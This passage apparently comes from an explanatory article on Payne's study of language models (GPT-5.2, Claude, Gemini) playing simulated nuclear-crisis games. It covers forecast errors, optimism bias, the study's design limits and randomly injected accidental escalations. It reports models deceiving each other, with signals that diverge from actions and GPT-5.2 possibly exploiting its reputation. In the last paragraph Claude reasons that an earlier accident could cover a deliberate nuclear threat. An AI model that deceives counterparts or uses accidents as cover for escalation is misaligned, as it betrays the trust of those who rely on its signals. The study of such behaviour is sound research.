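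Gemini was surprised, but it may not have been deceived. GPT-5.2's last signal matched its choice, and Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation. Gemini's error resembles the one Axelrod warned about, because restraint on earlier turns is weak evidence of what a player will do when it is about to lose. A player that considered the deadline would have given that record less weight.

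The models also misread each other's motives. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude went further than it announced, but attributed this to "poor self-calibration" rather than to a deliberate strategy.

Payne's figures show that only GPT-5.2 was optimistic on average. Over all turns, it underestimated its opponents by 43 points, while Claude overestimated them by 6 and Gemini by 55. Payne uses the term optimism bias for a different set of averages, which cover only the turns when a model underestimated its opponent. These were 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. Even an unbiased forecaster would underestimate on some turns, and an average over those turns alone would always look optimistic.

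The simulation gives better evidence that models deceive than that they are deceived. Payne could compare signals with actions directly, but could only infer from an opponent's forecasts and written reasoning whether it believed a signal. A more direct test would compare forecast errors after true and false signals. Payne also made the models' memory of past turns fade, apart from major betrayals, so the design may explain some of their failure to adapt. No people played the same games, and newer models have replaced all three.

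Payne's program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had taken the action could tell it was an accident. This happened in 86 per cent of games and would have confused any player. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will choose a nuclear strike, and a 5 per cent chance that one will happen by accident. After a strike, the odds that it was deliberate are 2 to 1, and studying the strike can't improve on that if both kinds look the same. The models recognised that this could help a deceiver. In one game, Claude reasoned that its earlier accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because its opponent couldn't tell that the first escalation had been a mistake.
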